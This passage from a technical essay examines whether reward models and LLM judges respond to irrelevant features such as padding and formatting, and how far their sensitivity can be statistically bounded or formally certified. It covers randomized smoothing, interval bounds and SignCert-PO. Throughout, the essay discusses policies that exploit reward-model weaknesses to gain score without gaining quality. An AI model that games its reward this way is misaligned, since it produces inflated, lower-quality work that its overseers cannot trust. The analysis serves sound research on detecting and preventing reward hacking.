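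*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) later used the same rewriting protocol and did find a preference for verbosity. The study built pairs of responses for 100 queries per feature and counted how often a model preferred the version with more of the feature. Models preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, because models should match the human rate, which is not necessarily 50%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

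These percentages and RATE's small averages can both be right. A model could prefer the verbose version by 0.1 points in 60 pairs and the concise one by 0.2 points in the other 40, and the average effect would be slightly negative. With 100 queries, a 95% interval for one model's rate also extends about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from an even split. Bharadwaj and colleagues always add the feature first and remove it second. If the second pass adds polish, nothing in their comparison cancels the resulting error.

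### Showing that an effect is small

If RATE finds no statistically significant effect of length, that doesn't show that a reward model ignores length. An ordinary significance test can reject the hypothesis of no effect but can't support it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect as a common mistake. Small samples make the problem worse, because they rarely yield significant results even when an effect exists. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that if two non-significant results count as a successful replication, researchers can almost always get one by keeping the samples small.

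Across the eight length examples, the average effect under RATE is 0.002, with a 95% interval from about −0.004 to 0.008. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant, but it also includes effects up to four times the estimate.

No statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero. An equivalence test instead shows that it lies within a stated tolerance δ. It starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the effect is at least δ in one direction or the other, and tries to reject it:

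H₀: |effect| ≥ δ, against H₁: |effect| < δ.

The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against effects of −δ or lower and one against effects of δ or higher. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to apply. Equivalence is established at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The tester must choose δ before the experiment. For the eight examples, the 90% interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.007, so the test would have passed with a δ of 0.01 and failed with a δ of 0.005.

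The same test can check whether edits left quality unchanged. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), annotators compared edited answers with the originals on a five-point scale where 3 means equal. They did this for two kinds of edit and four aspects of quality. All eight averages, each over 250 pairs, were within 0.06 of 3 and passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.30. This supports the claim that the edits did no harm on average, though some individual answers may have become worse.

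Choosing δ for a reward model is harder because it depends on how the developer will use the score. Reber and colleagues don't settle how an effect on the score changes a policy trained on it, but the formula for the optimal policy gives a rough guide. If β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, is 0.1, an effect of 0.1 on the score multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7, and an effect of 0.01 multiplies them by 1.1.

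Testing against a tight tolerance takes a lot of data. Suppose the true average effect is zero and the differences for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For an 80% chance of passing, a tester needs about 210 pairs when the tolerance δ is 0.1 and about 21,000 when it is 0.01. Even the larger number is affordable, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have 25,000 reviews rewritten twice.

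### Effects that cancel

An equivalence result, however tight, applies only to the average effect. The reward model described earlier adds a point for padding in advice and subtracts one in factual answers. On 500 pairs of each kind, its average effect is zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the 90% interval is about ±0.05. The model therefore passes an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.1, even though padding changes every score by a point.

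A tester who separates the two kinds of prompt gets estimates of +1 and −1 and sees the problem at once. A tester who doesn't know which groups to separate can instead average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs, but then the rewriter's errors no longer cancel. If each rewrite adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the score, the average gap between two rewrites is 0.56 even when the feature has no effect.

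A tester needs to know how much the score changes under edits that don't involve the feature. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, propose such a baseline for language models in general. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference is not significant. Most of the model's apparent sensitivity to gender was therefore sensitivity to edits in general.

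The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the edit under test. In one experiment, raising the share of altered text from 5% to 60% increased the rate of changed answers from 6% to 14%. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect strong effects. Swapping the patient's gender changed the smaller model's answer 87% of the time when the question was whether the patient was male.

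When a feature's effect is compared with that of a paraphrase, a null result means that the two effects are no different, not that the feature has no effect. If adding padding moves a reward model's score as much as a paraphrase does, the model has no special weakness for padding, but it isn't invariant to padding either. This matters because a policy can exploit the change in score whatever its cause.

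### No reversals in a thousand pairs

A developer may care less about the average than about how often an irrelevant edit makes a worse response outrank a better one. Call this a reversal. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 pairs independently, makes one such edit in each, and sees no reversals. If the true rate is p, the probability of that outcome is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

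p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0030, or 0.3%.

For large samples, the 95% limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to 0.46%. A single reversal among the 1,000 pairs would put the 95% limit at 0.47%. A tester needs about three million pairs without a reversal to lower the 95% limit to one in a million.

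Opposite errors don't cancel in this bound, as they can in the average effect. However, the bound doesn't count score changes that are too small to alter a ranking. Yang and colleagues found a clear example when they asked a language model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, yet the model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

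The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs come from 100 prompts, and whether a reversal occurs depends only on the prompt, the tester has just 100 independent observations, and the upper limit on the reversal rate is 3%. Repeated testing also weakens the bound. A reward model with a true reversal rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of showing no reversals in 1,000 pairs. If a developer tests 20 such models on fresh samples, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows no reversals, and publishing only that result would be misleading.

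*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, includes the question of how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, which applies equally to tests of reward models. A thousand edits that all append the same polite sentence give a bound for that sentence, not for padding in general. The bound also holds only for the distribution of prompts and responses used in the test. A policy optimised against the reward model draws from a different distribution, and it may find its highest scores in the 0.3% of cases that the bound does not rule out.

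## Can a limit be proved on how far the score can move?

A sensitivity bound is a proof that no edit in a stated set can move the score by more than ε. Unlike the sampled limits in the previous section, it does not depend on how often an edited text occurs.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested that developers could use formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) to check reward functions as well as policies, if it ever worked on large enough networks. Researchers have since certified several kinds of text model, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no published certificate that limits how far a full-size reward model's score can move when its input is edited.

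### Choosing the set of edits

A proof must specify exactly which edits it covers, most simply with a list of word substitutions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, list up to eight near neighbours for each word of a text and leave out those that would make the sentence much less probable under a language model. An edit may replace any number of words at once. In their example, "films" can become "movies" and "best" can become "better". They built the lists for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and neither swap changes that label. A reward model is a harder case, since "the best treatment" and "a better treatment" make different claims and may deserve different scores.

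Scoring every allowed text would prove a limit when the list is finite, but the list quickly becomes too long to score. If each of 20 words in a sentence has 5 options, the sentence has 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, versions, and a machine that scores a thousand texts per second would need about 3,000 years to score them all. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10³¹ allowed versions.

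Enumeration does work for very short responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (Language models process text in tokens, which are words or word fragments.) The reward models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

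The result is a complete list of scores, so no response is left unscored. For one 2-billion-parameter model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "Love" 4.28. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of "LOVE" relative to "Love" by 17. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. That effect remained in five of the ten models for this prompt after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word is.

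Going from one token to two squares the number of possible responses. Scoring all the two-token responses from the smaller vocabulary would take about 190 days at a thousand per second. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search, which finds high-scoring texts but can't prove that no text scores higher.

A different kind of set covers infinitely many inputs. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and the allowed set can be a ball around that vector. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) pick one word and allow its embedding to move anywhere within a distance ε. Such a ball is convenient for calculation, but most of its points correspond to no word, and it covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies inside.

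Most edits that matter for reward models are of neither kind. A tester would like a proof to cover every rewrite that makes an answer more flattering without changing its content, or every paragraph that restates what came before, but nobody has defined such a set in a form a proof could use. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an open problem and notes that researchers have not yet developed mathematical models that adequately describe changes of meaning in text. Without such a definition, no method can prove a limit on how far a change in tone or flattery moves the score.

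### Bounding the last layer

Once the set is fixed, part of the proof is easy. The final linear layer of a standard reward model computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the feature vector from the body of the network, w a fixed vector of weights and b a constant. If an edit changes h to h′, the constant cancels and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

| score before − score after | = | w·(h − h′) | ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h − h′‖,

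where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose w has length 2 and no allowed edit moves the features of either response by more than 0.1. Each score then moves by at most 0.2, and the margin between two responses moves by at most 0.4 even if someone edits both. A margin of 0.5 therefore stays at 0.1 or above, and the ranking cannot flip.

The inequality is exact only when the features move in the direction of w. In a model with 2,048 features, a change of length 0.1 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.004, while the same change along w moves it by 0.2. The bound has to allow for the worst direction because an optimised policy may move the features that way.

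The hard part is proving the assumption that the features move by at most 0.1. This requires a bound on the body of the network, which contains nearly all of its parameters. The most direct bound is a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. If the body has Lipschitz constant K, moving the embeddings by a distance r moves the features by at most K × r. With K = 1,000, this bound guarantees that the features move by at most 0.1 only if the embeddings move by at most 0.0001.

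*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) argues that reward models built from standard components have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. This justifies the approach, but the constant can still be far too large to be useful. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for all large networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers takes less computation, but the product can be arbitrarily far above the true constant.

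For example, suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer can stretch a change by at most a factor of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1.

### Following intervals through the network

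Interval bound propagation does better by using the particular text and edits. It replaces each number inside the network with a lower and an upper limit and carries both forward, layer by layer.

A toy reward model reads one number x from a word. The allowed words are "fine" (0.9), "good" (1.0) and "great" (1.1). The model computes two hidden values, a = ReLU(x) and c = ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is a − c.

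1. The smallest interval that contains all three words is 0.9 to 1.1.
2. So a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and c lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The score is at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 and at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

This is a valid proof that the score stays between 0.3 and 0.7. However, the true score is 0.5 for all three words, so this reward model ignores the choice of word. The method misses this because it combines the highest a with the lowest c, although both come from the same x and no word produces that combination. A developer who needed a proof that the score stays above 0.4 would not get one from this method, even though the claim is true. Ataei (2026) points out in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that when a verifier has no guarantee of how loose its bounds are, its users can't tell whether a weak certificate is due to a fragile model or to loose bounds.

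The slack grows with each layer. If every layer made the interval twice as wide as necessary, twelve layers would make it 4,096 times as wide as necessary. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by present standards.

Training can make the bounds tighter. Jia and colleagues added the upper bound on the worst-case loss to the training objective, which pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. Their models were 75% accurate on film reviews with adversarially chosen word substitutions, compared with 8% for models trained in the ordinary way and 35% for models trained with random substitutions. But these were small networks trained from scratch for one task. Nobody has shown that a modern reward model could still judge answers well after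 such training.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, pose an additional difficulty because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the text, a query and a key. The result determines how much each word draws on each other word. Ataei proves that this product, not the exponential function that follows it, makes attention hard to certify. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if both quantities vary within boxes, but an algorithm can find it efficiently for one attention unit, or head, if the allowed edits are a list of token substitutions. This is a reason to prefer word lists to balls, although the result covers a single head, not a whole network.

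Liu and colleagues improve the bound on the product itself. Suppose the query q and the key k both lie between 0 and 1. Then their product is at most q and also at most k. With q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so the limit from k (0.2) is much tighter than the limit from q (0.9). The best earlier method always used the same one of these two limits. Liu and colleagues choose a mixture of them for each product and let an optimiser adjust the mixtures until the proof succeeds or time runs out. Any mixture gives a valid bound, so the search affects only how tight the bound is.

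They tested this on classifiers of film and business reviews. For networks with six layers, they could certify balls up to 3.6 times as large as before. They still describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage, and their standard models are small. These have at most 6 layers and a width of 512, whereas an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a common base for open reward models, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Each certificate also covers changes to only one word of one text, so the developer needs a new proof for every new text the policy writes.

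### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the input many times, average the outputs, and prove a bound for the average.

Cohen and colleagues worked with image classifiers, but a choice between two responses is also a classification. Take the embeddings of responses A and B, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, and record which response scores higher. The smoothed preference is for the response that wins most often. In general, if the most likely class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the smoothed choice cannot change under any shift of the input shorter than

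R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With only two options, p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and A wins 90% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The radius applies to the two responses' embeddings taken together as one long vector.

The proof finds the worst case among all reward models for which A wins 90% of the time. Shifting the embeddings shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs. A's share of wins falls most when the model switches from A to B at a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case, a shift of length r lowers the share to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 lowers it to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to half. For any other model that starts at 90%, A's share after the same shift is at least as high.

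The tester has to estimate the true share of wins, so the result is a certificate at a stated confidence, not an absolute proof. If A wins all of 1,000 draws, the calculation used earlier for reversals gives a 95% lower limit of 99.7%, and the radius is 1.37. With 100,000 draws and no losses, the radius rises only to 2.0.

Developers usually need a bound on the score as well as on the ranking. Cohen and colleagues cite a version for any function whose values lie between 0 and 1. If the smoothed score of a text is s, then after any shift of length r it lies between

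Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ ).

For s = 0.7, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the limits are 0.63 and 0.77. Reward models usually give unbounded scores, so the developer must first convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, for instance with the sigmoid function. The bound then applies to the converted scores. Converting back to the original scale can make the bound much looser near 0 and 1, since 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009 on the converted scale but by 2.3 points on the original one.

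Unlike interval bounds, this bound holds around every input, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance what the policy will write. But it applies only to the averaged score. The original reward model may still give 3 extra points for a filler sentence repeated five times, so the developer has to train the policy on the average instead. If each average takes 1,000 evaluations, a training run that scores a million responses needs a billion evaluations.

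Noise also destroys information. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.0 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44%. For text, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that accuracy had to fall from 96% to 82% for an earlier smoothing method, SAFER, to gain some robustness.

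### Smoothing with missing words

For text, a tester can use random masking in place of normally distributed noise. The certificate then counts changed tokens, which is easier to interpret than a distance between embeddings. Suppose the developer hides each token independently with probability m, scores what remains on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages over many random masks. Now someone replaces d of the tokens. With probability mᵈ, the mask hides all d of them, and the reward model receives exactly the same input as before. In all other cases, the score can change by at most 1. Hence

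| average before − average after | ≤ 1 − mᵈ.

With m = 0.9 and two replaced tokens, the limit is 0.19, but this requires scoring answers with nine tenths of the text missing. If the developer hides only half the tokens, the limit for two replacements rises to 0.75, which is almost useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

Padding is much harder to handle. Suppose an edit can fill up to 200 blank positions at the end of a response with any text. To keep the limit at 0.1, the developer would have to hide all but about one token in 1,900. If a program could recognise the padding and delete it before scoring, the score would be exactly invariant to it without any noise, but padding is rarely easy to recognise.

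*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter limits of this kind, both for masking tokens and for replacing them at random. Finding the worst function consistent with the observed average is a version of the knapsack problem. Each possible noisy text is an item, and the solver picks the items that are likely under the original text but unlikely under the edited one. The method covers any function with a bounded score, so a developer could in principle apply it to a reward model.

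They applied it to safety detectors, which decide whether a request is harmful. On a standard set of harmful requests, a smoothed detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02, meaning that its verdict was guaranteed to withstand the replacement of about two tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 tokens, but only for replacements within a suffix. These are the largest text models with such a certificate for which results are available. Two tokens is still very little compared with the paraphrase search described earlier, which reworded each response at five positions and could repeat this for up to 15 rounds.

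*CluCERT* (2025), another smoothing method for language models, masks words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, so that the noisy texts remain plausible sentences. This should lose less information than masking alone.

### What has been certified so far

| Work | Model | Edits covered | What the proof applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2019 | Small classifiers trained for the purpose | Any combination of listed word swaps | The model itself |
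| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Transformers with up to 6 layers | Moving one word's embedding within a ball | The model itself |
| Ataei, 2026 | Single attention heads of GPT-2 small | Moving the head's inputs within a small region | One head |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Detectors based on GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B | Replacing about 2 tokens anywhere, or about 6 in a suffix | The smoothed detector |

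None of these models is a reward model. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proves lower limits on the total reward that an agent collects in games such as Pong when an adversary corrupts what it observes. That reward is the game's own score, and the proof is about the agent playing the game. Ono and colleagues certify a property of a learned reward model, but their certificate covers changes to the model's parameters, not to the text it reads. They also added noise to the input embeddings, but they only tested how often their quantity of interest survived in ten random samples and did not prove a bound.

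The size of reward models no longer explains the gap, because smoothing works on an 8-billion-parameter detector and would run on a reward model of the same size. A more serious problem is that smoothing covers edits that change the quality of a response. A proof that covers every replacement of two tokens also covers replacing "safe" with "unsafe", so a reward model with a tight bound over all such edits would give nearly the same score to "This dose is safe" and "This dose is unsafe". Tightening the bound therefore makes the reward model worse. This is less of a problem for safety detectors, since a harmful request usually remains harmful after two small changes.

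Balls around embeddings have the same problem. Adding a single "not" can make an answer false, while changing its tone from cold to friendly may alter a hundred words without changing any facts. A ball large enough to include the friendly version would probably include many false answers too. Lists of word swaps come closest to what a tester needs because a person can check each entry, but a sentence can still go wrong when several acceptable swaps are combined.

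Narrow certificates may be the most useful for now. A developer could list a few hundred stock phrases of praise, hedging or summary, add each phrase to every response in a test set, and score all the results. This enumeration gives an exact proof without relaxation or noise. The proof covers only those phrases on those responses, so a policy could still exploit a phrase that is not on the list.

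### Judges with a "bias bound"

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar offer a weaker guarantee that is much easier to obtain. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, give up the worst case and bound what happens under typical edits. They fix a set of 500 test questions, a judge that gives each answer a score, and a random procedure that rewrites an answer, for example by changing its format. They then measure the judge's sensitivity, Δ. This is the root-mean-square change in the whole list of 500 scores when the procedure rewrites one item. Finally, they add random noise to the scores. The guarantee is that

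Pr( the list of scores changes by more than τ ) ≤ δ,

where the probability covers both the random rewrite and the random noise.

They describe the method as adding noise calibrated to the measured sensitivity, by analogy with differential privacy, in which noise hides the influence of any one person's data. Their theorem works differently. It sets a maximum for the noise. With 500 scores, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the largest permitted standard deviation is about

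(0.5 − 14.1 × Δ) / 35.

The noise level is 0.014 for a judge with no sensitivity at all and 0.006 for a judge with Δ = 0.02, so the more sensitive judge gets less noise. Above Δ = 0.035, the method gives no certificate.

The guarantee therefore comes from the low measured sensitivity, not from the noise. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a rewrite changes the scores by more than τ is at most (Δ/τ)² even without noise. For Δ = 0.03 and τ = 0.5, that is about 0.4%, below the permitted 1%. Feuer and colleagues note that any smaller amount of noise also satisfies the theorem and makes the scores more useful.

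The guarantee is also narrow in other ways, most of which the paper acknowledges. It holds for the fixed test set and the chosen rewriting procedure, and it covers unknown biases only if their effect is no larger than the measured one. The definition considers changes to one item at a time, but a policy that learns a new format will use it in every answer. If all 500 scores moved by 0.035, the list as a whole would move by 0.78, which exceeds the tolerance. The theorem also assumes that Δ is known exactly, but the tester has to estimate it from a sample of rewrites, and the estimate may be too low.

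Feuer and colleagues tested four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B, and report that the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original scores. The paper gives the tolerance τ as 0.5 in the abstract but 0.05 in the description of the experiments, and it gives the correlation for one judge as both 88% and 81%.

Before adding noise, they also shrink all the scores towards a central value. Shrinking by a factor of ten divides the sensitivity by ten, which can make a failing judge pass the test, but it also divides the difference between a good answer's score and a bad one's by ten. If the centre is the same for every answer, shrinking doesn't change the ranking or remove any bias in it.

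The same trick would work on any sensitivity bound stated in points. Suppose a reward model has a proven bound of 0.1 points, and its scores for good and bad answers typically differ by 2 points. Dividing every score by ten reduces the bound to 0.01 and the typical difference to 0.2. If the developer also divides β by ten, the optimal policy stays the same. A reader comparing two reward models by their bounds therefore needs each bound as a share of the typical difference, which is 5% both before and after the division, or as a multiple of the β that the developer will use.

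## What can be certified when the reward model itself may be wrong?

The bounds in the previous section hold the reward model's weights fixed and limit what happens when the text changes. A developer can also hold the text fixed and ask what would happen if the weights were slightly different. The weights are learned from a limited number of noisy comparisons, and a different sample or random seed would have produced different weights. If a training decision comes out the same for every set of weights near the actual one, it does not depend on the chance details of a single training run.

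Researchers call the set of weights under consideration an uncertainty set. Ono and colleagues use one in SignCert-PO (Sign-Certified Policy Optimization), which changes how a policy learns from a reward model without changing the reward model.

### When an error reverses an update

SignCert-PO modifies Dr.GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, eight in most of the experiments. The advantage of a response is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An error in the size of an advantage mostly changes how fast the policy moves, whereas an error in its sign moves the policy in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues therefore define the certified sign-preservation radius as how far the reward model's weights would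 have to move before the sign flipped.

The radius has a simple formula if only the final linear layer can be wrong. With the score again written as w·h + b, let h̄ be the average of the feature vectors h in the group. The constant b cancels, so the advantage is

A = w·(h − h̄).

If the weights change from w to w + δ, the advantage changes by δ·(h − h̄). This is at most ‖δ‖ × ‖h − h̄‖ in size, and it reaches that limit when δ points along h − h̄. The shortest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

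Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

This result is exact, unlike interval bounds. Calculating it also adds almost no computation, because scoring a response already produces the response's features. A training step with Pythia 1B, a small open language model, took about 7.5 seconds with or without the calculation.

SignCert-PO then assumes the correct w lies within a distance ε of the learned one. It replaces each positive advantage with the lowest value that any w within that distance could give, and each negative advantage with the highest. Both replacements are equivalent to multiplying the advantage A by 1 − ε/Δ.

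Suppose w = (1, 0.5), b = 0 and ε = 0.2, and the policy generates four responses. Their average score is 0.625, and their average feature vector is (0.5, 0.25).

| Response | Features | Score | Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Weight | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.263 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.90 | 0.14 | −0.44 | 0.055 |
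| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| D | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.225 |

B and C are equally far from the average score, but B's features are much more unusual, so a smaller error in w could move B's score to the other side of the average. Changing w to about (0.92, 0.62) would give B the average score. Because ε allows larger changes than that, B's weight is negative. Training therefore makes B more likely, even though the reward model scores it below average.

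This goes further than ignoring an unreliable score, which would mean giving it a weight of zero. It also makes the value used in training jump when the advantage crosses zero. For a response whose features are as unusual as B's, the method uses about −0.18 if the advantage is just above zero and about +0.18 if it is just below. The method sets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of the responses gets a negative weight, and that share was 40% for the main result with Pythia 1B.

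### How well it worked

Ono and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and to follow instructions, and used a gold reward model as a proxy for true quality. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the policy's output above a reference response.

The comparison includes an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement among them. BSPO, a 2025 method, restricts the policy to text that its starting version could plausibly have written. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduced AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from the last-layer features of a single reward model to avoid the extra memory and computation an ensemble needs.

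| Win rate (%) | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
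| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, it trailed BSPO by 12 points and did no better than plain Dr.GRPO. With the 3-billion-parameter policies, it led AdvPO by one or two points, about as much as the results varied between random seeds.

The jump from 21.0% to 60.0% with Pythia 1B is partly due to the baseline's collapse. Dr.GRPO averaged 55.8% at its best point during training, and SignCert-PO's best was 62.1%, so with perfectly timed early stopping the gain is about 6 points. A developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop, so the larger figure is still relevant, but they also wouldn't know how to set SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize the gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts. With the share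 of negative weights at 10% instead of 40%, SignCert-PO's win rate was 20.3%, no better than the baseline's.

The method also needs a reasonable reward model and a KL penalty. When the reward model had overfitted to 2.3 million preference pairs, all six settings of SignCert-PO did worse than Dr.GRPO (56.1% at best, against 64.1%). With the penalty weight β at 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both methods. But the advantage doesn't depend on the particular gold model. When judged by Gemma 3 27B, which is unrelated to the other models, SignCert-PO scored 43.7% and Dr.GRPO scored 13.3%.

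It is less clear that the method works for the reason its design suggests. Ono and colleagues illustrate it with a small simulation of eight actions, two of which exploit the reward model. These two have the highest scores but very unusual features, so their radii are small and the method suppresses them. In the runs with Pythia 1B, however, responses with high and low weights hardly differed in their distance from the average features, but they did differ in the size of the advantage. A variant that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%, most of the way from 21.0% to 60.0%.

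So most of the benefit seems to come from how the method treats near-ties. An exploit that scores far above the rest of its group is not a near-tie, and it keeps most of its influence on training unless its features are extremely unusual.

### A stable preference for padding

The formula for the radius can also be written as

Δ = ‖w‖ × |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between w and h − h̄. The radius is therefore large when a response stands out in the direction that the reward model rewards. Whether the reward model is right to reward that direction doesn't enter the calculation.

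Suppose the responses in a group differ only in padding, and one of the features measures padding. If the reward model gives 3 points per unit of padding, every response has a radius of 3, while at 0.1 points per unit every radius is 0.1. So the more heavily a reward model rewards padding, the more robust its updates in favour of padding appear. This kind of certificate can support the claim that an update doesn't depend on small errors in the last layer, but it isn't evidence that the reward model ignores any feature.

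Even the claim about small errors is limited, because the radius treats the features as fixed. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, letting the rest of the network vary too can only shrink the radius, so the radius they compute is an upper limit on the one a developer would want. When they added random noise to all the weights, the rank correlation between a response's radius and how often its sign stayed the same was 0.72. That is good enough for deciding which responses to trust more, but it doesn't guarantee anything about an individual response.

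There is also no reason to think that the correct weights lie within ε of the learned ones, since ε comes from the batch, not from an estimate of the reward model's error. Using a ball of radius ε assumes that errors are equally plausible in every direction, but the training data usually determine the weights much better in some directions than in others. Ono and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative in which the uncertainty about w in a given direction shrinks with the number of training comparisons whose responses differed in that direction.

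The earlier dataset in which every hundred extra words bring one more useful fact shows how much this can matter. Let the two features be the number of facts and the number of words in hundreds, each with a learned weight of 0.25. Suppose each weight has a standard normal prior, and there are about 425 comparisons, each between two responses that differ by one fact and a hundred words.

- A response with one fact and a hundred words more than the group average has an advantage of 0.5. The standard deviation is only 0.1, so the sign is practically certain.
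- A response with a hundred extra words and no extra fact has an advantage of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71. There is a 36% chance that the correct sign is negative.

SignCert-PO's radii for the two responses are 0.35 and 0.25, so it would treat them similarly. The Bayesian version accounts for the lack of evidence in the data about whether words without facts deserve any reward. Like AdvPO, it needs the reward model's training data to do this, which developers who use someone else's reward model often don't have.

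A set shaped by the data still fails if the data consistently favour a feature unrelated to quality. If annotators preferred padded responses, more comparisons would make the Bayesian version assign a higher probability to padding being good.

### Several reward models instead of one

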